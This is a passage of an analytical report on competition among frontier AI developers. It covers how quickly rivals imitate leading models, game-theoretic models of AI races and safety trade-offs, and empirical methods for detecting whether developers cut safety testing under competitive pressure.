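The interval between the two releases doesn't appear in this formula. If DeepSeek would have finished R1 in January 2025 anyway, o1 had no effect. If it would have finished in March, o1 brought R1 forward by two months, and if it would have finished in July, by six months, which is longer than the interval.

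DeepSeek had clearly started some of the work before OpenAI released o1-preview. Seven months earlier, in February 2024, its mathematical reasoning paper *DeepSeekMath* presented the reinforcement learning method the company later used for R1. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November, ten weeks after o1-preview. If it had started from nothing in September and matched Mansfield's average imitator, OpenAI would have needed little more than three months to develop o1. DeepSeek therefore either imitated unusually fast or had a head start.

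DeepSeek could still have learned from o1's release which of its projects to give more chips. The model may also have supplied training data. Lambert recounts that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of bypassing restrictions on OpenAI's service to extract the models' hidden reasoning. If the accusation is true, o1 helped DeepSeek through distillation as well as by showing that the approach worked.

None of the three designs separates these possibilities well. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a new base model from December 2024, so a before-and-after comparison would combine the gain from V3 with the gain from reasoning. Comparing abilities doesn't help much either, because reinforcement learning works best in mathematics and programming, and DeepSeek would have improved most in those fields whether it copied the idea or found it independently. Every serious developer, including Google, knew about o1, so there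 are no unaffected companies from which to build a synthetic group. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025 as the first reasoning model from a company other than OpenAI to set an ECI record.

Causation could also run the other way. If OpenAI released a preview in September because it expected rivals to finish similar models soon, the interval is short partly because the rivals were already close. DeepSeek's internal records would be far more informative than the release dates. A sharp increase in the compute it assigned to reasoning just after 12 September would suggest that the release had a large effect, while steady growth since the spring would suggest a small one.

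### What withholding Mythos Preview preserved

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, so most rivals knew from reading about it that such a model was possible, but could not query it for ordinary distillation, which means training their own models on its outputs. If distillation matters a lot, followers should have taken longer to match Mythos Preview than to match models they could use.

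The clearest data concern hacking, where Zhipu reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after its announcement. That is within AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for the lag of open-weight models, measured mostly against models that the public could use. On this evidence, withholding Mythos Preview didn't noticeably lengthen the lead.

The comparison is rough because AISI looked back from the follower's release, while the five months are counted forward from the leader's announcement. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff got access, the lead was over six months. There is also no way to know how quickly Zhipu would have caught up with free access to Mythos Preview. If it would have needed only two months, withholding the model preserved three months of the lead.

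The test also ended early, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Fable 5 scored slightly above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview on ECI, so followers could now learn from a public model of about the same general capability, though not necessarily the same hacking ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes one distillation case that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Zhipu is also among the seven labs that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, so it may have made some of its progress by distilling weaker Claude models.

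A rival can gain some of a withheld model's abilities by distilling the same developer's public models. Lambert notes that leading companies use internal models to generate training data for the ones they sell. Whether rivals gained abilities from Mythos Preview this way is unknown, but the Alibaba operation targeted Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview.

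The benefit of closing one channel depends on which others remain open. Suppose a follower would need 12 months to match a model with no help, 9 with distillation, 8 with knowledge of the method, and 7 with both. On its own, distillation saves the follower 3 months. But if the follower already knows the method, blocking distillation delays it by only 1 month, from 7 to 8. To gain the full 5 months, the leader would have to withhold the model and keep the method secret, including from rivals who might hire its staff.

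## Predicting how a lead changes developers' behaviour

A leader that gains five months by keeping its model and method secret could spend them on safety work. Whether it would depends on what it expects its rivals to do and what they expect of it. Economists have used game theory, the mathematics of such mutual expectations, to model patent races since the 1970s. Their models differ even on whether a shrinking lead makes developers more reckless or more careful.

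### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

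Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ (delta) and chooses safety level s. The follower can let the leader win or undercut it:

payoff from letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

payoff from undercutting = s − Δ

To undercut, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then the probability that its AI works. It gains nothing by undercutting if s − Δ is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s × e ≤ Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so:

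leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ / e

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The follower would then get 0.2 whether it held back or undercut the leader, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.25 by holding back and 0.3 by undercutting, so it would undercut and the leader would lose. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the threat that it could makes the leader accept a 60% chance of disaster.

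Δ is measured in the capability that full safety would cost, so a lead in months has to be converted:

Δ = lead in months / months of delay that full safety would cause

Suppose full safety would take a year and enmity is 0.5. A leader that is six months ahead has a Δ of 0.5 and can adopt full safety. If the lead is one month, Δ is 0.083 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.17.

### What teams know, and how many there are

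Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ (mu), where a high µ means that capability matters much more than cutting corners. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, s. Giving up a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ per unit of safety, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But it also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ / (n × e), so teams choose that level, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

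The table gives the probability of disaster from their formulas for e = 0.5 and µ = 1.

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the model's parameters. At e = 1 and µ = 2, two teams have a 33% chance of disaster if each knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

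Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If µ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Only weak teams skimp on safety then, and a weak team seldom beats four others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

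In all these calculations, the highest score wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead varies how decisive a small advantage is, from slightly improving the chance of winning to making victory nearly certain. The race usually becomes more dangerous as a small advantage becomes more decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that, unless the race is highly decisive, public information is less risky than private information because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less.

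### Patent races

Economists' early models concern speed, not safety. In Loury (1979), *Market structure and innovation*, a firm's spending buys a chance per unit of time of making a discovery, and the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. Writing exp for the exponential function:

chance that a firm wins by time t = (its rate / all rates) × (1 − exp(−all rates × t))

If one firm has a 5% monthly rate and its only rival has 3%, the first firm eventually wins with probability 5/8. Its chance of winning within a year is 0.625 × (1 − exp(−0.96)), or 39%. A firm that has worked for two years has the same chance of winning next month as one with the same rate that started yesterday, so no firm can have a lead.

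In Loury's model, firms commit their spending at the start. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation of *Market structure and innovation*, they keep spending until one of them wins. Because of this difference, an extra rival lowers each firm's effort in Loury's model but raises it in Lee and Wilde's. AI developers spend in both ways, since they commit to data centres years ahead but can reassign researchers within weeks.

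*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) adds leads to models of patent races. Suppose a leader needs ten more months of work and its follower needs eleven, both can work equally fast, and each sees what the other does. The leader can always match the follower's pace, so the follower would spend its money for nothing. Even a tiny head start is therefore enough to make the follower quit, after which the leader can slow down.

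The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader, moving ahead without first drawing level. A follower with a 5% chance each month of a breakthrough that would put it ahead has a 40% chance of at least one in ten months. That chance may be worth funding, so the leader has to keep working hard.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues model firms that innovate repeatedly instead of competing for a single prize. Suppose a leader earns 10, a laggard earns 0, and two level firms earn 4 each. Pulling ahead from level is worth 6, and catching up is worth 4. If fiercer competition cuts the profits of level firms to 1 each, pulling ahead is worth 9 and catching up only 1. Fiercer competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate and laggards less.

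As a result, innovation rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. When competition is mild, many firms are level, so more competition increases innovation. When it is fierce, level firms don't stay level for long, so most industries have a discouraged laggard and more competition reduces innovation. Aghion and colleagues found this pattern in the US patents of British firms.

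### When the technology is dangerous

A follower that has little hope of winning safely may still gamble. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. An invented example shows the mechanism. Let winning be worth 0, losing −e and a shared disaster −1. A follower that waits will lose. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses:

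payoff from deploying = −0.2 − 0.4 × e

This is better than −e if enmity is above one third. If the follower were so far behind that it had only a 5% chance of winning, enmity would have to exceed 0.8.

Suppose the follower catches up and understands the technology better, which cuts the risk of disaster to 5% and changes nothing else. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower would have deployed even while behind, so catching up reduces the risk from 20% to 5%. At 0.2, it would have waited while behind but deploys once it has caught up, so the risk rises from zero to 5%. A close race can therefore be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one, depending on enmity and the follower's capability.

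Safety research can backfire for the same reason. At an enmity of 0.2, a follower facing a 20% risk would not deploy. If research lowers that risk to 9%, deploying becomes worthwhile, and the danger rises from zero to 9%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation.

There is some laboratory evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people in a game where each round offered a safe step forward or an unsafe step that was 50% longer. Players chose the unsafe step more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it. But this was an exploratory finding, made after the two preregistered hypotheses had failed. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, unlike the risk of a shared disaster.

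### Releasing first

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, looks at the release date. Two firms start level, their models improve with time, and the first to release gets more than half the market. A firm will release as soon as going first is worth as much as letting its rival go first and then following at the best time. Suppose quality approaches its maximum at 10% of the remaining gap per month and firms discount future profits by 2% a month. Qi's formulas then give:

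| First firm's market share | Release after | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 17.9 months | 83% of maximum |
| 60% | 5.7 months | 43% |
| 80% | 1.6 months | 15% |

A compulsory three-month review would lower quality if firms had to stop improving a model when they submitted it. With a 60% share, they would submit after 2.7 months instead of releasing after 5.7, and quality would fall to 24%. Developers can keep working on safeguards during a review, which weakens this result. A minimum quality standard avoids the problem because a firm gains nothing by submitting a model that will fail.

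### When leads compound

How hard developers race should also depend on how long a lead lasts. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies with gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, which provides data and money for still better AI, while imitation pulls the follower up. With only one gap, this reduces to:

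monthly growth of the gap = compounding rate − imitation rate

If compounding adds 5% to a lead each month and imitation removes 3%, a six-month lead grows to 7.6 months in a year. If the rates are swapped, it shrinks to 4.7 months. Sytsma's simulations produced both growing and shrinking leads, and leads could compound through deployment and investment even if AI didn't speed up its own development. In these simulations, intervening early helped the follower much more than waiting until the gap was wide.

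Sytsma doesn't model safety choices or loss of control, so the work bears on racing indirectly. If leads compound, losing first place hurts a developer more. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that means higher enmity and less safety.

### Warnings that rivals distrust

A leader that discovers a danger could warn its rivals, but they may suspect a trick to slow them down. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. It expects the leader to warn for certain if the danger is real, and 30% of the time if it isn't. After a warning, the rival should raise its probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27%. If the rival could check the evidence, so that the leader would risk a false warning only 3% of the time, the probability would be 79%.

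*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, finds that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying it themselves. A shorter lead would therefore make warnings more credible. In the same model, developers who fear losing their position can set the level of evidence they would act on so high that even compelling warnings fail.

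A rival may not hold back even if it believes a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that everyone can verify the warning. A developer usually finds a dangerous capability by building it, so the warning also reveals its progress, and a rival may invest sooner. Advanced developers have more to lose from revealing their progress, so they stay silent more often. Subsidising reports produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to speed up the rival.

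### Whether AI is a race at all

Most of these models end when somebody wins. Arbel and Tokson object that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing in the space race, and that a country with better military AI has only a temporary advantage unless it permanently disables its competitor. They also see few of the network effects that would let an early commercial leader keep its customers. They think self-improving AI might be an exception, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to let rivals catch up.

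The objection is strong against models with one all-or-nothing prize. Even in those models, the distance to the finish matters, and *To regulate or not* (2019) treats races with a near finish and races with a distant one as separate cases. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that companies can have reason to race without any finish line.

Their two firms earn profits continuously. A firm's profits rise at rate a with its own capability and fall at a lower rate b with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Summarising that risk as one effective hazard rate gives two cutoffs:

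racing is stable, and lasting restraint is not, if hazard < (1 − g) × (a − b)

restraint is stable, and racing is not, if hazard > (1 − g) × a

An outcome is stable if neither firm would gain by changing only its own plan. With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and both outcomes are stable between them. At a hazard of 0.9, two level firms would both do better with restraint. But if one firm is slightly ahead and its rival never slows down, the leader gets 0.345 per unit of current profit by racing and 0.340 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races even though there is no prize to win.

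Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that the race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would race even if it were sure the other would hold back. Arbel and Tokson are therefore right that the race metaphor misleads about what there is to win, but the incentive to race remains even without a finish line.

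### A lead that shrinks from six months to one

Suppose a leader's advantage falls from six months to one. Qi's firms start level, so that model has no lead to vary. The others give these answers:

| Model | Effect of the shorter lead | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.17 in the example above | A follower can win by cutting safety |
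| Loury; Lee and Wilde | None | Past work doesn't raise the chance of success |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | None without leapfrogging; with it, a follower that had quit may return | Firms see each other's progress |
| Aghion and colleagues | More innovation if the firms become level | Level firms gain most by pulling ahead |
| Stafford and colleagues | More danger at moderate enmity, less if enmity is high and the follower capable | Followers understand the technology less well |
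| Sytsma | Same tendency to grow or shrink, but easier to reverse | Rates don't depend on the size of the lead |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | More credible warnings | Close rivals can nearly check the evidence |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Leader more willing to pause if the hazard is high enough | Firms can answer each other's restraint |

Some of these answers are compatible, because research speed and safety are different choices. The sharpest conflict is between Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader cuts safety when a rival gets close, and Fudenberg and Koh's, in which the leader may pause. Armstrong's teams choose once, so a leader that adds safety only makes itself easier to beat. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so a leader can let its rival catch up and then hold back together with it. The leader loses less by waiting when its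 lead is short.

The same assumption reverses the effect of knowing more about rivals. In Armstrong's model, this knowledge is dangerous because a team can see when it has to gamble. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms may race forever if they learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, even where fast detection would have stopped them. Faster detection isn't always better, though, because it also lets a firm wait for its rival to stop first.

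AI developers fall between these cases. They respond to each other's releases every few months, which favours the models with repeated choices. But they can hide a stronger AI system for weeks, and a rival cannot easily see how much safety work they have dropped. The leading companies can leapfrog each other, so a lead of a month or two is unlikely to make a rival quit.

### The numbers the models need

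Turning any of this into a forecast requires values for the models' parameters.

| Parameter | What researchers have so far |
|---|---|
| Lead in months | Estimates, often several months apart |
| Delay that full safety would cause | A free choice in the models |
| Enmity | A free choice in the models |
| Advantage from being first | A free choice in Qi's model |
| Risk of disaster at each level of safety | Scenario values and judgement |
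| Chance of leapfrogging | Past changes of leader, but no fitted rate in these models |
| Time needed to notice a rival's change of pace | Delays for a few models, and older data from other industries |
| Compounding and imitation rates | Partial estimates with wide ranges |

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a precise result can depend on such choices. In its model, three developers decide how much computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each gains from arriving first but considers only its own share of the danger it adds for all three. They go from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on research, set to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

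The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on this research, then set the strength of competition to make them do so. The model therefore can't be used as evidence of how strongly developers race. Gan uses it to estimate the size of the slowdown under a common limit and how much each cause contributes to the difference in catastrophe risk. Competition for the prize explains 65% of that difference, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the causes, but only 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

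Even the simple formula from *Racing to the Precipice* predicts very different changes in safety when a lead shrinks from six months to one. If full safety takes 12 months and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety drops from 1 to 0.17. If full safety takes 24 months and enmity is 1, the leader's safety drops from 0.25 to 0.04, so the leader was already reckless with a six-month lead. If full safety takes 10 months and enmity is 0.1, the leader's safety stays at 1.

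## Finding out whether developers are racing

The models give conflicting predictions about whether a leader whose lead shrinks from six months to one month would drop most of its safety work or none of it, so researchers have to look at what developers do. The test for racing is whether a developer's choices respond to its rivals' positions. A company that takes two years over a model is racing if it would have taken three without a rival close behind. Speed alone is not evidence of racing, because a company whose research is going well might release a model every six weeks even without competitors.

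### Reaction functions

Economists write such a response as a reaction function, a rule that gives a firm's choice for each situation its rivals might put it in. For testing before a release, a simple version is:

weeks of testing = usual level + r × lead in months + s × unsolved safety problems − d × demand

A developer's lead is measured against its nearest rival and is negative if the developer is behind. Unsolved safety problems are a proxy for readiness, since a developer that finds serious faults late will probably test for longer. Demand matters because waiting customers give even a monopolist a reason to release sooner. The measure of racing is r, the number of weeks of testing a developer gives up for each month of lead it loses. If r is 0.5 and the lead falls from six months to two, testing gets two weeks shorter. If r is zero, the developer isn't racing on testing, even if it tests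 very little. A similar equation can describe the time between releases.

Estimating r is hard because developers' choices also move together for reasons unrelated to rivalry. Suppose two companies each raise their research budget by half of any increase they see in the other's. A new kind of chip then makes research more productive, and each wants to spend an extra $10 billion before considering its rival. Each also responds to the other's increase, so each ends up spending $10 billion / (1 − 0.5) = $20 billion more. The figures would be the same if the companies ignored each other and each wanted to spend an extra $20 billion on the new chips.

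A shock that reaches only one company distinguishes the two cases. If the companies are racing and only the first can use the new chips, its budget rises by $13.3 billion and its rival's by $6.7 billion. If they ignore each other, the rival's budget doesn't change.

Grieser and Liu (2016) used the junk-bond crisis of 1989 and a tax holiday in 2004 as shocks of this kind to the finances of American firms. Firms invested more, patented more and poached more employees when money was tighter for their competitors. An AI developer might also react to a rival's weakness by pressing harder, so researchers shouldn't assume that a longer lead always makes a company relax.

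### Disk drives

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied whether disk-drive makers innovated more when they trailed the leader. He compared the storage density of each firm's best drive with the industry's best between 1971 and 1988. He also measured whether the firm brought out a denser drive, how much denser it was and how long it took. According to Gilbert, who reviewed the research on competition and innovation, the firms that innovated most had drives with 25% to 74% of the leading density. The leader was less likely to improve its drives, made smaller improvements and took longer to make them.

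Lerner controlled for technological opportunity, access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. The pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own use, which should care less about rivals. That supports racing as an explanation, but there are others. Gilbert points out that it should be easier to improve a mediocre drive than the best one. A leader also gains less from a new drive because it takes sales from the leader's old one. Igami used data on disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate that this loss of sales explains at least 51% of the gap in timing between innovation by new entrants and by established firms.

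AI followers can also copy the leader. A follower that gains points faster than the leader therefore fits Lerner's pattern whether or not it is racing.

### Drug research

The best-known test of whether companies respond directly to rivals' spending found little sign that they do. For *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson obtained confidential records from ten drug companies that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years of spending on narrow research programmes, such as one class of blood-pressure drugs. Cockburn explains in *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999) that they accounted for discoveries that could prompt every company to invest at once by identifying the 100 most cited life-science papers each year.

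A programme's spending depended almost entirely on what the company had spent on it the year before. After the adjustment for shared shocks, a programme's spending was only weakly correlated with rivals' spending. Rivals' successes didn't use up the opportunities, since a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself. Nine other firms patented drugs of the same blood-pressure class within eight years of the first, so coming second could still be worthwhile.

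The result doesn't rule out racing. Cockburn notes that followers may give up when a leader gets too far ahead, which would also weaken the correlation. Gilbert adds that the records show what companies spent after they had all adjusted to one another, not how any of them would have responded to a change by one rival. Drug companies also keep programmes running for years, while an AI developer can reassign researchers within weeks. A weak response among drug companies is therefore only modest evidence about AI developers.

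### Speed and quality in structural biology

Neither study measured whether competition makes the work worse, which is the main worry about AI. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured this among biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists compete to publish first, and a public database records how long they took and how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to involve a race than those at the 10th.

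To account for the possibility that important proteins are also harder to map, Hill and Stein used publicly funded consortia as a comparison group. The consortia aim to map many proteins and published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs. The table gives the change from a low-potential protein to a high-potential one.

| | Time taken | Quality, in standard deviations |
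|---|---|---|
| Competing labs | 2.5 months less | 0.7 lower |
| Consortia | 1.8 months more | 0.3 lower |
| Difference | about 4 months less | 0.4 lower |

If important proteins are equally hard for both groups, the last row estimates the effect of competition. The estimate may be too small, because scientists in the consortia probably care a little about being first too.

Hill and Stein also made a more direct comparison, between structures that were the subject of a race and those that weren't. The difference in quality almost vanished. They think this is because scientists respond to the competition they fear, which a record of actual races measures poorly. The same problem could hide racing in AI, because a developer that wrongly believes a rival is about to launch may cut its testing even if the capability index shows it has a comfortable lead.

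### Release dates and testing time

The most visible indicator of racing among AI developers is the time between releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 ten weeks after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 six weeks after that. Interpreting the change requires knowing the developer's earlier intervals and how much capability each release added. A company that used to gain 5 points every 15 weeks and now gains 2 points every 6 weeks is progressing at the same pace in smaller steps. Even a real increase in pace could come from better research tools rather than racing. A launch date that a company moved forward after a rival's announcement would be much stronger evidence of racing, but companies seldom publish their planned dates.

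Testing time is closer to what matters for safety. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers had far less time with models before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection with capped use, so they couldn't finish large evaluations. These accounts come from some testers and don't show how common the problem is across companies. A proper baseline would list the days and computing power each tester received for each earlier model, along with how much the new model differed from the last.

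Developers may test less before release for reasons other than racing. A small update needs less testing, and a developer short of chips may limit testers' access. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants outside tests to take place during training, because a dangerous model could do harm before it is released. If developers followed his advice, they could spend fewer days testing just before release while improving safety.

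Complaints may also understate the problem, because developers grant access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side".

### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the usual report on its safety tests, and still had not published one on 9 April (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The baseline is unusually clear here because Google had promised such reports at the White House in 2023 and made similar promises at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after launching the product, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short.

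Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the report was coming. A late report is therefore weak evidence of skipped tests, although outsiders couldn't check Google's statement without the report. Three companies fell short within a few months. They could have been hurrying because of one another, or they could equally have been responding to the same change in policy. The new US administration had just withdrawn an executive order on AI and promised lighter regulation, which made a late report less risky for every company.

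To tell these apart, researchers could record the delay in reporting on each major model and check whether it grows when a rival gets closer. They would need to analyze recent delays separately where a law now requires a report by a fixed date, because a punctual report would show that the developer complied with the law, not that it faced little competitive pressure.

### Investment, hiring and statements

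Google was on track to spend $190 billion in 2026, and its free cash flow had turned negative by July, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*. But its cloud revenue had grown by 82%, so demand may explain much of the spending. A comparison with the spending justified by Google's own demand forecasts would help show whether it is racing. Any excess could be a response to rivals, or a bet that the forecasts are too low.

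Google had also lost prominent researchers, including Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic. Rivals may have hired them to weaken Google or to get ahead of it. But some employees said publicly that they resigned over a deal with the Pentagon, and Google said it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier. A few famous departures are weak evidence of racing without data on how many researchers moved in each direction and what pay they were offered, compared with earlier years.

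Statements can reveal motives that can't be inferred from numbers. One Google DeepMind employee told Axios that the company hadn't made AI agents for programming a priority while it hurried to defend its search business against ChatGPT. If this is right, Google was reacting to a rival, and the reaction slowed its work on programming agents. However, this is one anonymous person's explanation after the fact. Public statements by leaders are even less reliable, because they are also addressed to investors, recruits and governments. Meta's Alexandr Wang responded to Google's July releases with "Gemini who?", which is evidence of rivalry but not of any change in Meta's schedule. Internal messages from before and after a rival's launch would be far better evidence, especially if they showed a plan changing.

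### Restraint in 2026

Several events of 2026 don't fit the simplest account of racing, in which a developer releases as soon as it can whenever a rival is close. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and OpenAI paused part of its training in August. At the start of October, Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected cyber defenders and partners until it had done more tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026).

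Google's decision is the most informative of the three because Google had a lot to gain from a quick public launch. It had spent the summer behind, and Argon was about level with OpenAI's best model. But the remaining tests concerned performance as well as safety, so Google may have delayed partly because Argon was unfinished. Delays can also have causes other than caution. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late in July, and Google employees blamed low morale, an explanation Google disputes.

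On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

This is good evidence that competition doesn't override every other consideration in release decisions, but much weaker evidence about research. A company can hold back a model from customers and use it to build the next one faster, and Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Researchers should estimate separate reaction functions for releases and for research. They should also allow for the possibility that developers respond strongly to rivals, but only up to some level of danger. A developer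 might cut two weeks of routine testing because a rival is close and still refuse to release a model that it considers catastrophic.

### What a small panel could show

A panel follows the same developers over time. Five developers over eight quarters would give 40 observations, and researchers could fit:

weeks of testing = developer's usual level + level common to the quarter + r × lead + s × unsolved safety problems − d × demand

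The developer's usual level accounts for lasting differences between developers, such as a more cautious culture. The level common to the quarter accounts for changes that affect all developers, such as a new testing tool or a change in the law. The lead should be measured at the start of the quarter, based on when models first worked internally. Longer testing shortens a lead measured by release dates, which would hide racing.

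The equation has 15 unknowns: five developer levels, seven differences between quarters, and r, s and d. With 40 observations, that leaves 25 for judging the errors. If each developer releases a major model in only half the quarters, there are 20 observations and only five are left over.

Suppose that r is 0.5 and that, once the developer and quarter levels are removed, leads typically vary by two months and testing typically varies by two weeks for reasons unrelated to leads. With 40 observations, the 95% interval would extend about 0.4 either side of the estimate, which is barely narrow enough to distinguish r from zero. With 20, it would extend about 0.9 either side, and the study would probably fail to detect the racing. Errors in measuring leads make racing even harder to detect. If half the variation in measured leads is noise, the estimate shrinks towards 0.25.

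Adding more tests for each model would measure safety work more precisely, but it wouldn't help much because even with fifty tests per release, there would still be only 20 or 40 different leads to compare. The common quarterly level can also hide racing. If Mythos Preview had made every other developer hurry equally, the equation would treat most of that response as a shared shock.

Events that affect one developer can provide better evidence. If Google's delay in the summer of 2026 came from problems inside the company, its rivals' leads over Google grew for reasons unrelated to their own testing. If developers are racing, those rivals should then have tested for longer, provided that Google was the competitor they worried about. One such event is weak evidence, but researchers could study several, including security incidents, chip shortages and the loss of key staff.

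A survey experiment would not be limited by the small number of developers. Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a research project seemed to the scientists they surveyed, and those who believed competition was fierce planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Researchers could ask 300 employees of AI companies how long they would test a described model, telling half that the nearest rival is six months behind and half that it is one month behind. If answers typically vary by three weeks, the survey could detect a difference of about a week. The answers would be hypothetical, and employees may not admit they would cut testing, so the result would probably understate racing.

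## Asking forecasters and reading markets

A survey of employees can show how one company's staff would respond to a close rival. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how other companies would respond, which it can't measure before it decides. It can instead ask people with a good forecasting record, as OpenAI did before it released GPT-4 in March 2023.

### The GPT-4 exercise

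OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* has a short section on "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this concern as one reason for spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before launching GPT-4.

OpenAI chose forecasters based on their track records in forecasting competitions. It asked them to predict how changes to GPT-4's release, such as its timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold access, would affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters expected several changes to reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising it more quietly than GPT-3's.

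OpenAI didn't explain why it decided against the further delay. It did say that recent launches had shown quiet publicity to have limited effect when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use. It was presumably thinking of ChatGPT, which it had released less than four months before GPT-4. Its rival Anthropic released the first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, so that launch can't have been a response to seeing GPT-4 on the market.

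In a separate analysis of international stability, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. It also listed conditions that could intensify acceleration, such as government innovation policies and know-how passed between scientists.

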